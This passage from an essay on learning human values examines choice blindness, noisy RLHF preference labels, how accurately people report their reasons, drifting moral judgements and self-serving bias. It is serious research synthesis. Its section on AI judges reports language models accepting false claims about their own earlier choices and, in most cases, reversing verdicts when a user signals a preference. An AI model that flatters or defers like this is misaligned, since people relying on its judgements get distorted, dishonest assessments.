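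The computer always moved the answers to just past the midpoint, where people might feel less sure anyway. Rieznik and colleagues therefore compared altered answers that people had accepted with unaltered ones near the midpoint. Average confidence was still lower for the altered answers (74 out of 100) than for the unaltered ones (80).

People may also accept a swap because they trust the record. In *Depolarizing American voters*, participants corrected 12% of the changes to their political answers when the researchers used a magic trick on paper, but 41% in a second experiment with a less magical procedure. The experiments also differed in other ways. One suggested explanation is that people reason, perhaps unconsciously, that since they filled in the form, the answers must be theirs unless they made several large mistakes. This inference is sensible because paper surveys don't normally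 change. If people do reason this way, choice blindness partly measures how far they trust a record over their own memory.

Someone who misses the swap sincerely gives an unfaithful reason, and someone who notices and plays along does so knowingly, so a learner can't rely on either reason. But playing along is easier to fix. A button labelled "this isn't what I picked" would probably get many of the people who notice to report the swap, though it wouldn't help with those who believe the answer shown is their own.

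### The written reason and the recorded choice

Wu presents the experiment as a challenge to the preference labels used in RLHF, which record which answer people preferred. But the website recorded each choice before it swapped anything, and participants could see both answers when they chose. A person can pick the better of two essays for good reasons and still fail to recognise it a minute later.

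The experiment casts more doubt on the written reasons. It shows that people can explain a choice they didn't make, and the justifications they wrote after missing a swap were about as long as those for real choices and took about as much time to write. But it shows that people's ordinary reasons are just as detached from their choices only if they explain real choices in the same way as false ones. The 69 justifications that matched the original answer are evidence against that assumption, because those participants apparently remembered something about what they had picked. So we can't infer *f*, the probability that a reason is faithful, from the share of swaps that people miss.

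To discredit the label, researchers would need to show that the choice itself is unstable or that something irrelevant produced it. The simplest test is to show people the same pair again without reminding them what they picked. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) did this with ten people, who compared pairs of AI answers to their own questions and repeated 75 of the comparisons three days later. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called it much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

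Suppose each person has a settled preference and the same chance of misreporting it each time, independent of their other answers. With an error rate of 20%, two answers from the same person would agree 68% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Labels like these are noisy but far from random, and the Bradley–Terry model already allows for some random error.

Another test is to ask for the same judgement in different words. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, analysed 281 cases in which the same annotator rated the harmfulness of two prompts with the same meaning. The two ratings were within 15 points of each other on a 100-point scale in 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Less consistent annotators also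 tended to give lower harm ratings, so averaging over more people wouldn't necessarily remove the error.

Passing both tests wouldn't prove that a label is correct. Someone who always prefers the longer answer will be perfectly consistent, but a learner could wrongly conclude that she prefers those answers for their honesty.

### Training on flipped labels

To test how much damage wrong labels would do, Wu also trained reward models on the Anthropic dataset after flipping some of its labels at random. The strength of the signal, measured as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, halved when Wu flipped about 16% of the labels for a small model and 33% for a larger one. These flips were in addition to any errors already in the dataset.

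The models' accuracy at predicting which answer people preferred hardly changed. For the small model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu flipped 10% of the labels and by 4.5 points at 30%. Wu concludes that developers who check only accuracy could miss serious corruption.

But part of the narrowing is expected, because the Bradley–Terry model should produce a smaller gap when labels are noisier. If 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the gap is about 2.2 points. If a random 20% of the labels are then flipped, 74% of the labels will still favour A, and the gap will fall to about 1.05. A still scores higher, but with less certainty.

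Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the chosen answers with a model trained on the unflipped labels. Picking answers this way helped less as the share of flipped labels grew. At 50%, where the labels carry no information, it was no better than choosing at random. The corrupted models still gave their chosen answers higher scores when they had more answers to choose from. This would happen even if the scores were meaningless, because the highest of 64 scores tends to beat the highest of eight. So a developer can't take rising scores as evidence that the answers are improving.

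Flipping labels did the most harm on close calls. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps, the signal almost disappeared, whereas flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This is worrying because people are probably least consistent on close calls. But Wu flipped every label in the targeted group, and real annotators aren't that unreliable. Even when people in the three-day test had only a slight preference, they chose the same answer again more than half the time.

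Wu flipped all these labels deliberately. The experiment on human annotators didn't produce any flipped labels. The training results therefore show what would happen if many labels were wrong, but we need other evidence to establish how many are.

### AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare answers. Wu tested fifteen models on 200 pairs of answers. After a model had chosen an answer and explained why, Wu calmly told it that it had chosen the other one and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted the false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six did so between 4% and 33% of the time.

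This test was easier than the human one, because a model could look back at its first reply in the conversation. Wu made it harder by having the models state their choice without any explanation. Four models then accepted the false claim significantly more often, and the rate for DeepSeek-R1 rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six others still almost always noticed it was false, perhaps because they reread the two answers.

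The models did much worse when Wu correctly stated which answer they had chosen but said the other was much better and asked them to reconsider. The thirteen models with clean data gave in at a median rate of 91%. Because Wu had correctly told them what they chose, this is sycophancy rather than choice blindness. An AI judge may therefore keep track of its choices better than a person does, but still not give independent verdicts if the person asking reveals a preference. Wu's models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

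### Rejecting one's own argument

Choice blindness can also show how people judge their own reasons when they think the reasons are someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. Participants then saw each problem again, with their own answer alongside an answer and argument supposedly from someone else, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told participants that they had given a different answer, and presented their actual answer and argument as the other person's.

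About half of the participants said afterwards that they had noticed, and the researchers excluded their results. The rest rejected their own argument 56% of the time, more often when it supported a wrong answer (66%) than when it supported the right one (41%). In a second experiment with 174 people, the rejection rates were 58% overall, 69% for wrong answers and 43% for right ones.

In the second experiment, people also gave a quick answer before writing their explanation. Writing the explanation rarely led them to change that answer, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. They seem to have become critical only when they thought the argument was someone else's. This fits Mercier and Sperber's theory that people are better at judging reasons than at producing them.

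There are other possible explanations. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a magazine article about the study, points out that the people who noticed the swap tended to have done well on the problems, so the remaining participants may just have been paying less attention. The design also makes it hard to tell whether participants were responding to the argument or to the answer. Those who had originally been wrong saw the right answer presented as their own, and may have kept it because it looked right, whatever they thought of the argument against it.

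If the result carries over to morality, a system could wait a week, show Dana her own reason as if it were a stranger's, and ask whether it justifies condemning the lie. A reason she accepts then would be better evidence of a principle she holds than one she has only given to defend herself. But Trouche and colleagues used logic problems, which have right answers, so they could check that people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. A learner has no known right answer about Tom's lie, so it couldn't tell whether Dana rejected her reason because it was bad or because it came from someone she thought she disagreed with.

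## How accurate people's reports are and how stable their judgements

The survey with identical stockings and the experiments with swapped answers show that people can be badly wrong about their own reasons. But the researchers looked for or created situations that would produce mistakes, so a learner can't use the results to estimate the usual value of *f*, the probability that a reason is faithful. To estimate that, researchers have to study ordinary choices and work out what drove them.

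### Comparing reports with choices

Researchers usually test the accuracy of people's reports by having each person make many choices between options that differ in the same few features. They find the weights on those features that best predict the person's choices, much as a reward model finds scores. The person also reports how much each feature mattered, and the researchers correlate the reported weights with the fitted ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of weights rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no tendency to rise and fall together.

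Suppose Dana reads a hundred pairs of lies and says each time which lie was worse. These numbers are invented:

| Feature of the lie | Weight fitted to Dana's verdicts | Weight Dana reports |
|---|---|---|
| It harms somebody | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| The victim trusted the liar | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The liar says something false instead of staying silent | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| The liar gains from it | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| The liar is Tom | 0.6 | 0 |

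The correlation is 0.65 over all five features but 0.99 over the first four, so a researcher who never varied who told the lie would conclude that Dana knows herself almost perfectly. The method tests only what people know about the features that researchers think to include.

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) used this method in five studies with 1,144 people. In the first two studies, participants made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, with a table listing nine features of each, such as size and kitchen quality. In the third, they chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one film they had picked. The other two studies tested how well outsiders could do.

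Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone weighs all the features and adds up the results. Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might decide based on a single feature, treat every feature she cares about as equally important, or note which option is better on each feature without considering by how much. Only 40% of participants used none of these shortcuts.

The average correlation was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for films. The averages for homes are slightly inflated because about half of those participants had used only one feature and could get a perfect score by naming it. Without participants of this kind, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. People were less accurate in describing how they had combined the features. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared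 with about 17% expected from guessing.

Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. Their average prediction was 0.44, and nobody predicted more than 0.80. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. A designer who relied on these predictions would have discounted people's reports too heavily, at least for reports about renting homes.

People could report their reasons accurately without introspection. Nisbett and Wilson hold that people guess at their own reasons as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of 421 observers all the choices one earlier participant had made, and paid them according to how accurately they estimated that person's weights. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 for the people who had made the choices.

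The people who made the choices therefore knew something that the observers didn't. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, though it might have come from memories of past choices or from people's theories about themselves ("I'd hate a small home"). This alternative is less likely because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers with similar backgrounds to the people they were judging did no better than other observers.

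Simulations showed that the researchers needed about a hundred choices to measure one person's weights. A learner that already has that many of someone's choices can fit the weights from them and doesn't need that person to report the weights. Reporting nine weights takes far less time than making a hundred choices, so the reports are most useful to a learner that has few choices and can't easily get more.

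Participants' accuracy ranged from almost perfect to worse than chance. Reasoning ability, attention and several other traits didn't reliably predict who would be accurate. Questionnaires about self-insight didn't either, so a learner can't find the people with a high *f* by asking people how well they know themselves.

### Why other studies give lower figures

Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, report that earlier studies typically found correlations between 0.40 and 0.70 for weights measured in different ways. In their own four studies, people chose between imaginary schools, and the average correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.54. Parents of high-school children did no better than a general sample. In 16% to 21% of decisions, people's reported weights favored a different school from the one they chose.

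Part of the shortfall comes from the method. In Cash and Oppenheimer's first study, 191 people made 14 choices, each among three schools with seven features, then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. The correlation between these reported weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged 0.52. Simulated people who chose exactly as their reported weights implied averaged only 0.79, because 14 choices are too few to estimate somebody's weights very precisely. The real participants should therefore be judged against 0.79 instead of 1.

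The two teams also correlated different things. Morris and colleagues correlated each person's nine weights with the nine she reported, then averaged across people. Cash and Oppenheimer took one feature at a time, such as graduation rates, and tested whether people who said they cared more about it made choices that depended on it more. If everyone puts size first and traffic last, and says so, the first correlation will be high even if nobody knows whether she cares about size more than her neighbour does.

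The first kind matters if a system is meant to learn what Dana cares about most, and the second, for which the evidence is weaker, matters if it is meant to learn how her values differ from her colleagues'. Neither correlation estimates *f*, because a person can report her weights fairly well in general and still be wrong about what influenced her in one case.

People's reports about their moral judgements are likely to be less accurate than their reports about homes. Morris and colleagues note that real choices seldom come laid out in tables, and that people may be less aware of a feature when nobody lists it for them. They also warn that in social choices people may prefer not to know about their own biases, or may know about them and not report them. Dana, for example, has a motive to leave the last row out of her table, while someone choosing a home has little reason to hide that they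 care about the kitchen.

Participants were also told to pay attention to how they were choosing, and they had a hundred similar choices to learn from. Dana judged Tom once, in a bad mood, and didn't expect anyone to ask her to explain. On the other hand, people may think harder about moral decisions than about which trailer to watch, which could make their reports more accurate.

### Who should get the kidney?

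In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which of two patients should get a kidney when only one is available. Participants imagined they were on a hospital committee. They first said which facts about a patient ought to matter, then decided three cases and explained each decision. Finally, they read five general strategies, such as going with your gut or giving each feature a weight, and rated how well each described what they had done.

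Many participants said that weighting features was the strategy that fitted them best, but when the interviewer asked about their weights, they could say only that some features counted for more than others. They also often confused how they had decided with how they thought a hospital should decide. Keswani and colleagues concluded that they learned more from the reasons people gave for particular decisions than from these general descriptions.

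One participant explained that it made no difference whether a patient had one child or two, because the suffering would be enormous either way. The same person ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed small, and based the decision on the five-year difference in how long the patients would live. Somebody who says only "I give a lot of weight to dependants" leaves all of this out. Half of the participants used thresholds like these, or otherwise didn't count each extra year or child equally.

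This suggests that a value learner should ask Dana why Tom's lie was wrong instead of asking how she judges lies. To explain a particular case, she has to say how much harm is enough, or whether the manager's trust still counts if the report was trivial. A general question invites her to recommend a policy rather than describe how she judges. She may sincerely endorse that policy, and a learner interested in her principles would want to hear it.

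More detailed reasons aren't necessarily more accurate. Each participant decided only three cases, far too few to fit weights and check the reasons against those weights, and Keswani and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't detect influences that people didn't mention. The interviews show that case-by-case reasons contain more for a learner to use, but they don't show how much of it is true.

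They also raise a problem for the studies that do check reports against choices. Suppose someone gives patients the same bonus for having children, however many they have. A weighted sum adds the same amount for every child, so the best fit gives too little credit for the first child and too much for the third. If she says that having children matters a lot but the number doesn't, her report is accurate even though it disagrees with the fitted weight, which is wrong.

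Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, developed a model that can represent such rules. It first transforms each feature, for instance by reducing the number of children to whether a patient has any, and then compares the two patients on the transformed features. The transformation of one feature can depend on others. For example, one interview participant said that children matter only if they are young. On kidney decisions, the model predicted people's choices as well as or better than the alternatives, and the rules it learned can be inspected.

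Morris and colleagues argue that a badly fitting model adds noise and so makes people look less accurate than they are, which would make the study's figures lower bounds. That seems right when the model only gets the shape of a rule wrong. But a model that omits a feature, as the four-row version of Dana's table did, can overstate people's accuracy.

### The same case on another day

People may not have the fairly settled weights we have so far assumed they can report. Ghafouri and colleagues describe a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that on several political issues people's answers hardly predicted what they said when asked again. Many of them seem to have had no opinion and to have answered to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant. Converse called such answers non-attitudes.

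Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these from constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. They may change when different considerations come to mind, but they still carry some information about which considerations the person takes seriously. For example, somebody who picks answer A three times out of four has a weak preference for A that a learner can use. If a person's ratings of a routine greeting vary wildly, they probably have no preference about it.

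We might hope that moral judgements are steadier than this. If Dana condemns Tom's lie on Monday and excuses it on Tuesday, her colleagues will want to know why, though they wouldn't mind if she wanted soup one day and salad the next.

Boerstler and colleagues (2024) tested the stability of people's judgements by showing them the same pairs of imaginary kidney patients at different times. Participants changed their answers to controversial pairs about 10% to 18% of the time, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. The groups were small, with fewer than 50 people each.

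In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2026), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale. They analysed data from 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed the attention checks. Sessions were about two days apart on average. In each session, participants made 60 choices, each between two patients who differed in up to eight features, including how long they had waited, how much they drank before their diagnosis and how many violent crimes they had committed. Six cases came up twice in every session, with the features in a new order and sometimes with the patients' sides swapped, so that people wouldn't recognise them.

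Response stability measures how consistently one person answers one of these repeated cases:

$$\text{response stability} = \frac{\text{number of times she gave her usual answer}}{\text{number of times she saw the case}}$$

A participant's usual answer is the one she gave at least half the time, so the measure runs from 0.5 to 1. On average, participants changed their answers between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were steadiest when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less steady when the features were evenly split.

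On the hardest cases, participants departed from their usual answer 20% of the time, which is more than halfway from perfect consistency to tossing a coin. They saw each repeated case six to ten times. With so few repetitions, someone who tossed a coin every time would normally get one answer more often by luck, and would depart from it only 34% to 38% of the time.

An error rate of 20% would also explain how often people chose the same AI answer again in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Because of this inconsistency, the study tested its models only on comparisons in which people had called one answer much better. That is reasonable for a clean test, but doing the same with moral judgements would remove the hard cases, where people might most want help.

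Keswani and colleagues argue that the changes weren't just random noise, because people changed their answers more often when they found a case difficult, considered more features or took longer to respond. This isn't very convincing, because random slips in the Bradley–Terry model are most common on close calls, so harder cases would produce more changed answers even if nobody's values had shifted.

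### When the weights themselves change

The researchers' other measure, model stability, bears more directly on whether values moved. For each participant, Keswani and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session's choices. They then had two of these models predict that person's choices in 10,000 random pairs of patients, and compared the predictions:

$$\text{model stability} = \frac{p_{\text{observed}} - p_{\text{chance}}}{1 - p_{\text{chance}}}$$

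Here *p*<sub>observed</sub> is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and *p*<sub>chance</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 85% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7. A value of 1 means that the models always agree, and 0 means that they agree no more often than they would by chance.

A person can have low response stability and high model stability, or the reverse. Dana might apply the same principles every week but waver on close calls, which would make her responses less stable than her model. Or she might give the same answers to the six repeated cases while slowly coming to care more about harm, a change that would show up only in her other choices.

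The two kinds of stability usually went together (a correlation of 0.65). When the researchers split people at the median on both measures, 147 were stable on both, 153 were unstable on both, and about 50 fell into each of the mixed groups. Noise would produce some of this link, because a model fitted to 60 erratic choices will itself be erratic. But a person's models also agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12), which noise alone doesn't explain. This suggests that some people's values, or at least their ways of deciding, shifted over a couple of weeks.

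People with unstable judgements were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on 80% of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The gap was only 5 points for a language model trained on everyone's choices together, but that model made more errors in every group.

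Some of this extra error is unavoidable. If somebody departs from her usual answer to a case at random 20% of the time, no learner can predict her answer to that case more than 80% of the time. The researchers' other test, which trained a model on one session and tracked its error rate over later sessions, is more informative. For people who were unstable on both measures, the rise in errors over time was statistically significant in three of the four comparisons and narrowly missed significance in the fourth. Random slips should be as common soon after training as they are a week later, so this again points to real change, unless people became more careless.

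Unstable answers can also change what a group appears to think. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from data on harmful prompts, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This doesn't show that the new majority was right. The removed annotators tended to see less harm, so excluding them could remove a point of view along with the noise.

### Are consistent people better at describing themselves?

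If people with stable judgements also reported their reasons accurately, a learner could use repeated cases to find the people whose reasons it should trust. The extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) has some evidence on whether they do. Participants who finished all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them and ranked the features. They could also describe their strategy in their own words. The researchers compared these reports with how much each feature mattered in models fitted to the same people's choices.

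The gap between the scores and the fitted models seems to have been largest among the people whose answers were most stable. They used few features but reported that several mattered, while people with less stable answers used many features and said so. The differences between groups were borderline significant, and the researchers found no significant differences when they used the rankings or the written descriptions instead.

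People who answer consistently don't necessarily report accurately how they decide, and may even be less accurate. In the study of homes, by contrast, people who used a single feature could usually name it. Perhaps people are more willing to admit that they chose a home for its size than that they gave somebody a kidney on the basis of one number, which sounds callous. That is only a guess, and the two studies measured accuracy in different ways.

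If this is right, a learner should be careful with long lists of considerations. Dana may say that she thought about the harm, the manager's trust, Tom's workload and the company's reputation, when only one of these decided her judgement and she mentioned the others because they seemed like things a fair person would mention.

### Order effects among philosophers

Perhaps people give unstable answers because they have never thought much about kidneys, and careful thinkers would be more consistent. Professional philosophers are an obvious group to test, since many have studied the standard moral dilemmas for years.

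Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, showed philosophers and two groups of non-philosophers hypothetical cases in different orders. The cases tested the principles about means and side effects and about acts and omissions, and the idea that bad luck can make someone more blameworthy. The order affected all three groups' verdicts, and philosophers were about as susceptible as the others.

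The researchers then asked about the general principles behind the cases. Whether the philosophers endorsed these also depended substantially on the order in which they had seen the cases. This is a more serious problem for a value learner than unstable verdicts, because the learner asks for reasons in the hope of getting principles. The philosophers seem to have adjusted their principles to fit the verdicts they had just given.

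That isn't unreasonable in itself, since people reach reflective equilibrium by making such adjustments. But if reading the same cases in another order would have led someone to a different principle, her equilibrium isn't very stable.

A learner also has to deal with order effects differently from random slips. If everybody sees the cases in the same order, asking more people won't remove the bias, because it shifts all their answers in the same direction. Shuffling the cases, as Keswani and colleagues did, balances the effect out over a large group. It doesn't help much with a single person, who can see each case for the first time only once. A learner could at least ask Dana about her principles on a different day from her verdicts, and check whether she still endorses the principles she gave straight after condemning Tom.

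### A change of mind or a slip?

When Dana's verdicts differ, a learner has to decide which ones to use. Suppose she has a fixed view of Tom's lie but misreports it at random 20% of the time. Her latest verdict will be wrong 20% of the time, while the majority of five verdicts will be wrong only about 6% of the time. So if the differences are noise, the learner should combine all five verdicts. But if Dana changed her mind after the third verdict, the majority will reflect her old view, and the learner should use only the last two.

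The order of a person's answers helps a little in telling noise from a change of mind. Verdicts that switch back and forth look like noise, whereas three of "wrong" followed by three of "fine" look like a change of mind. But if someone gave each answer three times in a random order, all of one answer would come before all of the other one time in ten. A learner that followed hundreds of people would therefore find many apparent changes of mind that were only chance. It could ask people the same question dozens of times, but they would start to remember their answers.

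A clear change in Dana's verdicts doesn't show why she changed them. She may have learned that the manager had told Tom to report the work as finished, or noticed her resentment and corrected for it. She may also have been tired all week and stopped caring who lied to whom. A learner has good reason to adopt her new verdict in the first two cases but not in the third, yet all three can produce the same verdicts.

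Keswani and colleagues found an example of this in their data. The people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features over the sessions, and their choices fit two explanations. They may have become bored and started to take shortcuts, in which case an AI system should learn from their earlier, more careful choices. Or they may have started out unsure what mattered and gradually worked it out, in which case their later choices are the better guide.

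Existing training methods don't identify whether a person's inconsistent choices come from a real change of mind or from random slips. Some give more weight to recent choices, which suits a change of mind, and others are designed to tolerate noisy labels, which suits random slips. Researchers have to know which problem a person has before choosing a method, and one dataset can contain people with each. Keswani and colleagues conclude that this is a fundamental limit of learning from choices alone, and that researchers need to collect people's reasons too.

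Their conclusion depends on a normative assumption as well as on missing data. Even if we knew that Dana reached her new verdict by thinking about fewer things, we would still have to decide whether she had judged more wisely or more lazily. Keswani and colleagues call some changes legitimate, such as those caused by new information, and others arbitrary, such as those caused by fatigue. Most people would probably agree with these examples, but many changes are harder to classify. If Dana becomes more forgiving after a holiday, she may have recovered her judgement or just be in a good mood.

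Asking for reasons can also cause the changes in opinion that a learner is trying to explain. In the kidney interviews, 4 of the 20 participants changed an opinion during the interview. Two of them reversed their view on whether dependants matter when the interviewer asked them why. Another had said that a patient's working hours were irrelevant, but then used them as a sign of quality of life, "even though I said that shouldn't matter". These people may have been discovering what they thought, or they may have been coming up with something to tell the interviewer.

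When Dana explains why she changed her mind, her explanation may be unfaithful, like any other stated reason. But unlike another verdict, it lets a learner derive predictions. Suppose she says she now thinks employees may mislead a manager who sets impossible deadlines. If that is what changed, she should also become more lenient towards other people with impossible deadlines, including people she has never met, but not towards somebody who lies to a friend. If she was only tired, or had warmed to Tom, her other verdicts shouldn't follow this pattern.

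A learner could therefore use the reason Dana gives to choose the next few cases, and use her verdicts on them to decide whether to believe that reason. This would distinguish a new principle from a slip, but it wouldn't show that the new principle was an improvement, since she might have adopted it the week she missed a deadline herself.

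## Preferences and reasons that serve the speaker

Suppose Dana misses a deadline and tells her manager that the work is nearly done. The same week, she decides that employees may mislead a manager who sets impossible deadlines. She may be right, but she has an obvious motive for thinking so.

She could favour herself in other ways too. She could admit that everyone would be better off if people told the truth, but say she would still rather stay out of trouble. Or she could leave a colleague's email unopened because she suspects he spent the weekend covering for her, and she would feel obliged to own up if she read that he had.

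If Dana admits that she is putting herself first, a learner can rely on her answer. If she has talked herself into a convenient principle, her answer is sincere but may mislead the learner. If she never opens the email, she can truthfully say that she didn't know she had harmed anyone.

### Cars for other people

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys about self-driving cars that must sometimes kill either pedestrians or their own passenger. In one survey, 76% of 182 Americans thought it more moral for the car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But in another, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian.

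The researchers then asked 259 people to imagine riding in the car with somebody else, such as a family member. On average, people still rated the sacrifice as moral. They also rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car, from 1 to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them and their relative.

In another survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. They did this three times, according to how moral each program was, how comfortable they were with it in other people's cars, and how likely they were to buy a car that used it. A program that would kill the passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for other people's cars, but only 33 for likelihood of buying.

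These respondents acknowledged that the car they wanted was not the more moral one, so a learner can record both their moral judgments and their buying preferences if someone asks about each. A learner that used only purchases might infer that people think passengers matter more than pedestrians, while one that used only moral ratings would predict that people would buy cars they probably wouldn't. The surveys involved no real purchases, though, so the purchase ratings are people's guesses about what they would do.

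A law could require every self-driving car to minimise deaths, but most people didn't like that idea either. Among 393 people, the median likelihood of considering buying one was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues worry that the law could cause more deaths than it prevented if it delayed the switch to safer cars. People may likewise refuse to use an AI system built around the values they praise.

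### Bargainers who believe their own side

People who want more for themselves can often find a respectable principle that justifies it. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an experiment by Messick and Sentis in which one person had worked seven hours for $25 and another had worked ten hours. Equal hourly pay would give the second worker $35.71, and equal total pay would give $25. People who had supposedly worked the ten hours thought $35.24 was fair, on average. When someone else had supposedly worked them, people thought $30.29 was fair. A learner that asked only those who had supposedly worked ten hours would conclude that nearly everyone believes in equal hourly pay.

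Babcock, Loewenstein and others studied this in more detail using a real lawsuit from Texas, in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. They assigned one student to each side and gave both the same 27 pages of testimony. Each student guessed how much a judge had awarded and said what settlement would be fair. The pair then had 30 minutes to agree on a payment, and their legal fees rose every five minutes. If they failed to agree, the payment was the judge's award of $30,560.

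Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers’ Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, describe a 1993 version of the experiment with 160 students. Students on the motorcyclist's side guessed an award $14,527 higher than those on the driver's side did. When asked what settlement a neutral third party would consider fair, they named a figure $17,709 higher. Each side also remembered more of the arguments in its own favour.

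The students seem to have believed their guesses about the judge, because exaggerating would have lost them a bonus for accuracy. The bonus was only a dollar, but Stark and Milyavsky cite another study in which an offer of 100 euros didn't reduce this kind of bias. But researchers can't pay people for the right answer about fairness, so some students may have named an extreme figure as fair because they were about to negotiate.

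In a 1995 experiment described in Autor's lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (2006), researchers tested whether taking a side causes the bias by varying when students learned which side they were on. Some students knew their side before they read the testimony, while others learned it only after reading the testimony and judging what was fair. The researchers expected students to find it easier to read the testimony in a biased way than to revise a fair estimate they had already made. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude from this line of research that people evaluate information selectively and that the resulting bias makes negotiations fail.

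Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, and pairs again settled less often if they knew their sides first. But the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner call the replication successful, which seems to overstate the result.

The gap in judgements of fairness has replicated better. Stark and Milyavsky raised the sums in the case by half to allow for inflation and gave it to 468 law students, who acted as lawyers for one side. Among students given no help to reduce their bias, the motorcyclist's lawyers thought a fair settlement was $16,351 higher than the driver's lawyers did. Relative to the spread of answers, this gap was about as large as in 1993, even though the students represented a client rather than themselves.

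Babcock and Loewenstein also found a bias in a field study of pay negotiations between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. They asked each side which other districts were comparable to its own. Autor notes that these answers could have been strategic. This concern applies less to the students, who had a reason to guess the judge's award accurately.

Giving people more facts may not help. In simulated negotiations where failure to agree led to a strike, Thompson and Loewenstein (1992), in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict*, found that more background information made the bias worse. If Dana reads a longer file on how her manager sets deadlines, she may just find more excuses in it.

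### Principles that depend on the victim

The bargainers disagreed about the facts of a messy case, so each side could believe the evidence favoured it. Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009), in *The motivated use of moral principles*, tested whether people also change their general principles to suit the conclusion they want. The motive in their study was political rather than financial.

Researchers asked 88 students whether it was right to push a man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. For half the students, the man was called Chip Ellsworth III, a name Americans tend to associate with white people, and the 100 were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. For the others, he was called Tyrone Payton, a name Americans tend to associate with Black people, and the 100 were members of the New York Philharmonic. The students also said whether they agreed with general statements, such as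 that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

Liberal students supported the sacrifice, and the principle behind it, more strongly when the victim was Chip. The answers of more conservative students did not reliably depend on the victim. The researchers found the same pattern in 176 people who read about throwing an injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat. Yet when they asked some of these people whether their answers would have been different if the man had been of another race, 92% said no.

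Conservatives did the same thing in a study early in the Iraq War, in which 144 students read about an attack that would foreseeably kill innocent civilians. Conservatives were more willing to accept the attack for the greater good when American forces killed Iraqis than when Iraqi insurgents killed Americans, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

The differences were modest, and most of the tests only just reached statistical significance. The researchers also combined people's verdicts on the case with their answers about general principles into a single score, so the results don't show how much people's principles changed. Even so, the results are a reason for caution about any learner that trusts general statements more than verdicts, because somebody who says that core principles must never be broken may be thinking of one particular victim.

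In another experiment, 38 students judged both trolley cases back to back. Their scores on the two cases were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), and they all said that race shouldn't matter. But liberals' scores still depended on which case they read first. Those who began with Tyrone scored 0.45 standard deviations below average on sacrificing him and 0.51 below average on sacrificing Chip. Those who began with Chip scored 0.19 above average on both.

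A learner that tested these liberals for consistency would have found almost no inconsistency. They applied their principle evenly once they had stated it, but their feelings about the first victim seem to have influenced which principle they stated. Dana might be just as consistent. After she excused her own lie, she might excuse someone else's too, and the learner would count that as confirmation.

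### Choosing not to know

Someone who lies doesn't need a convenient principle to excuse the lie if she can avoid learning that it hurt anyone. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang studied this kind of avoidance in *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2006). In the basic version of the experiment's game, a player chooses either $6 for herself and $1 for a stranger, or $5 for each of them. Most people choose the equal split, which looks like good evidence that they care about fairness.

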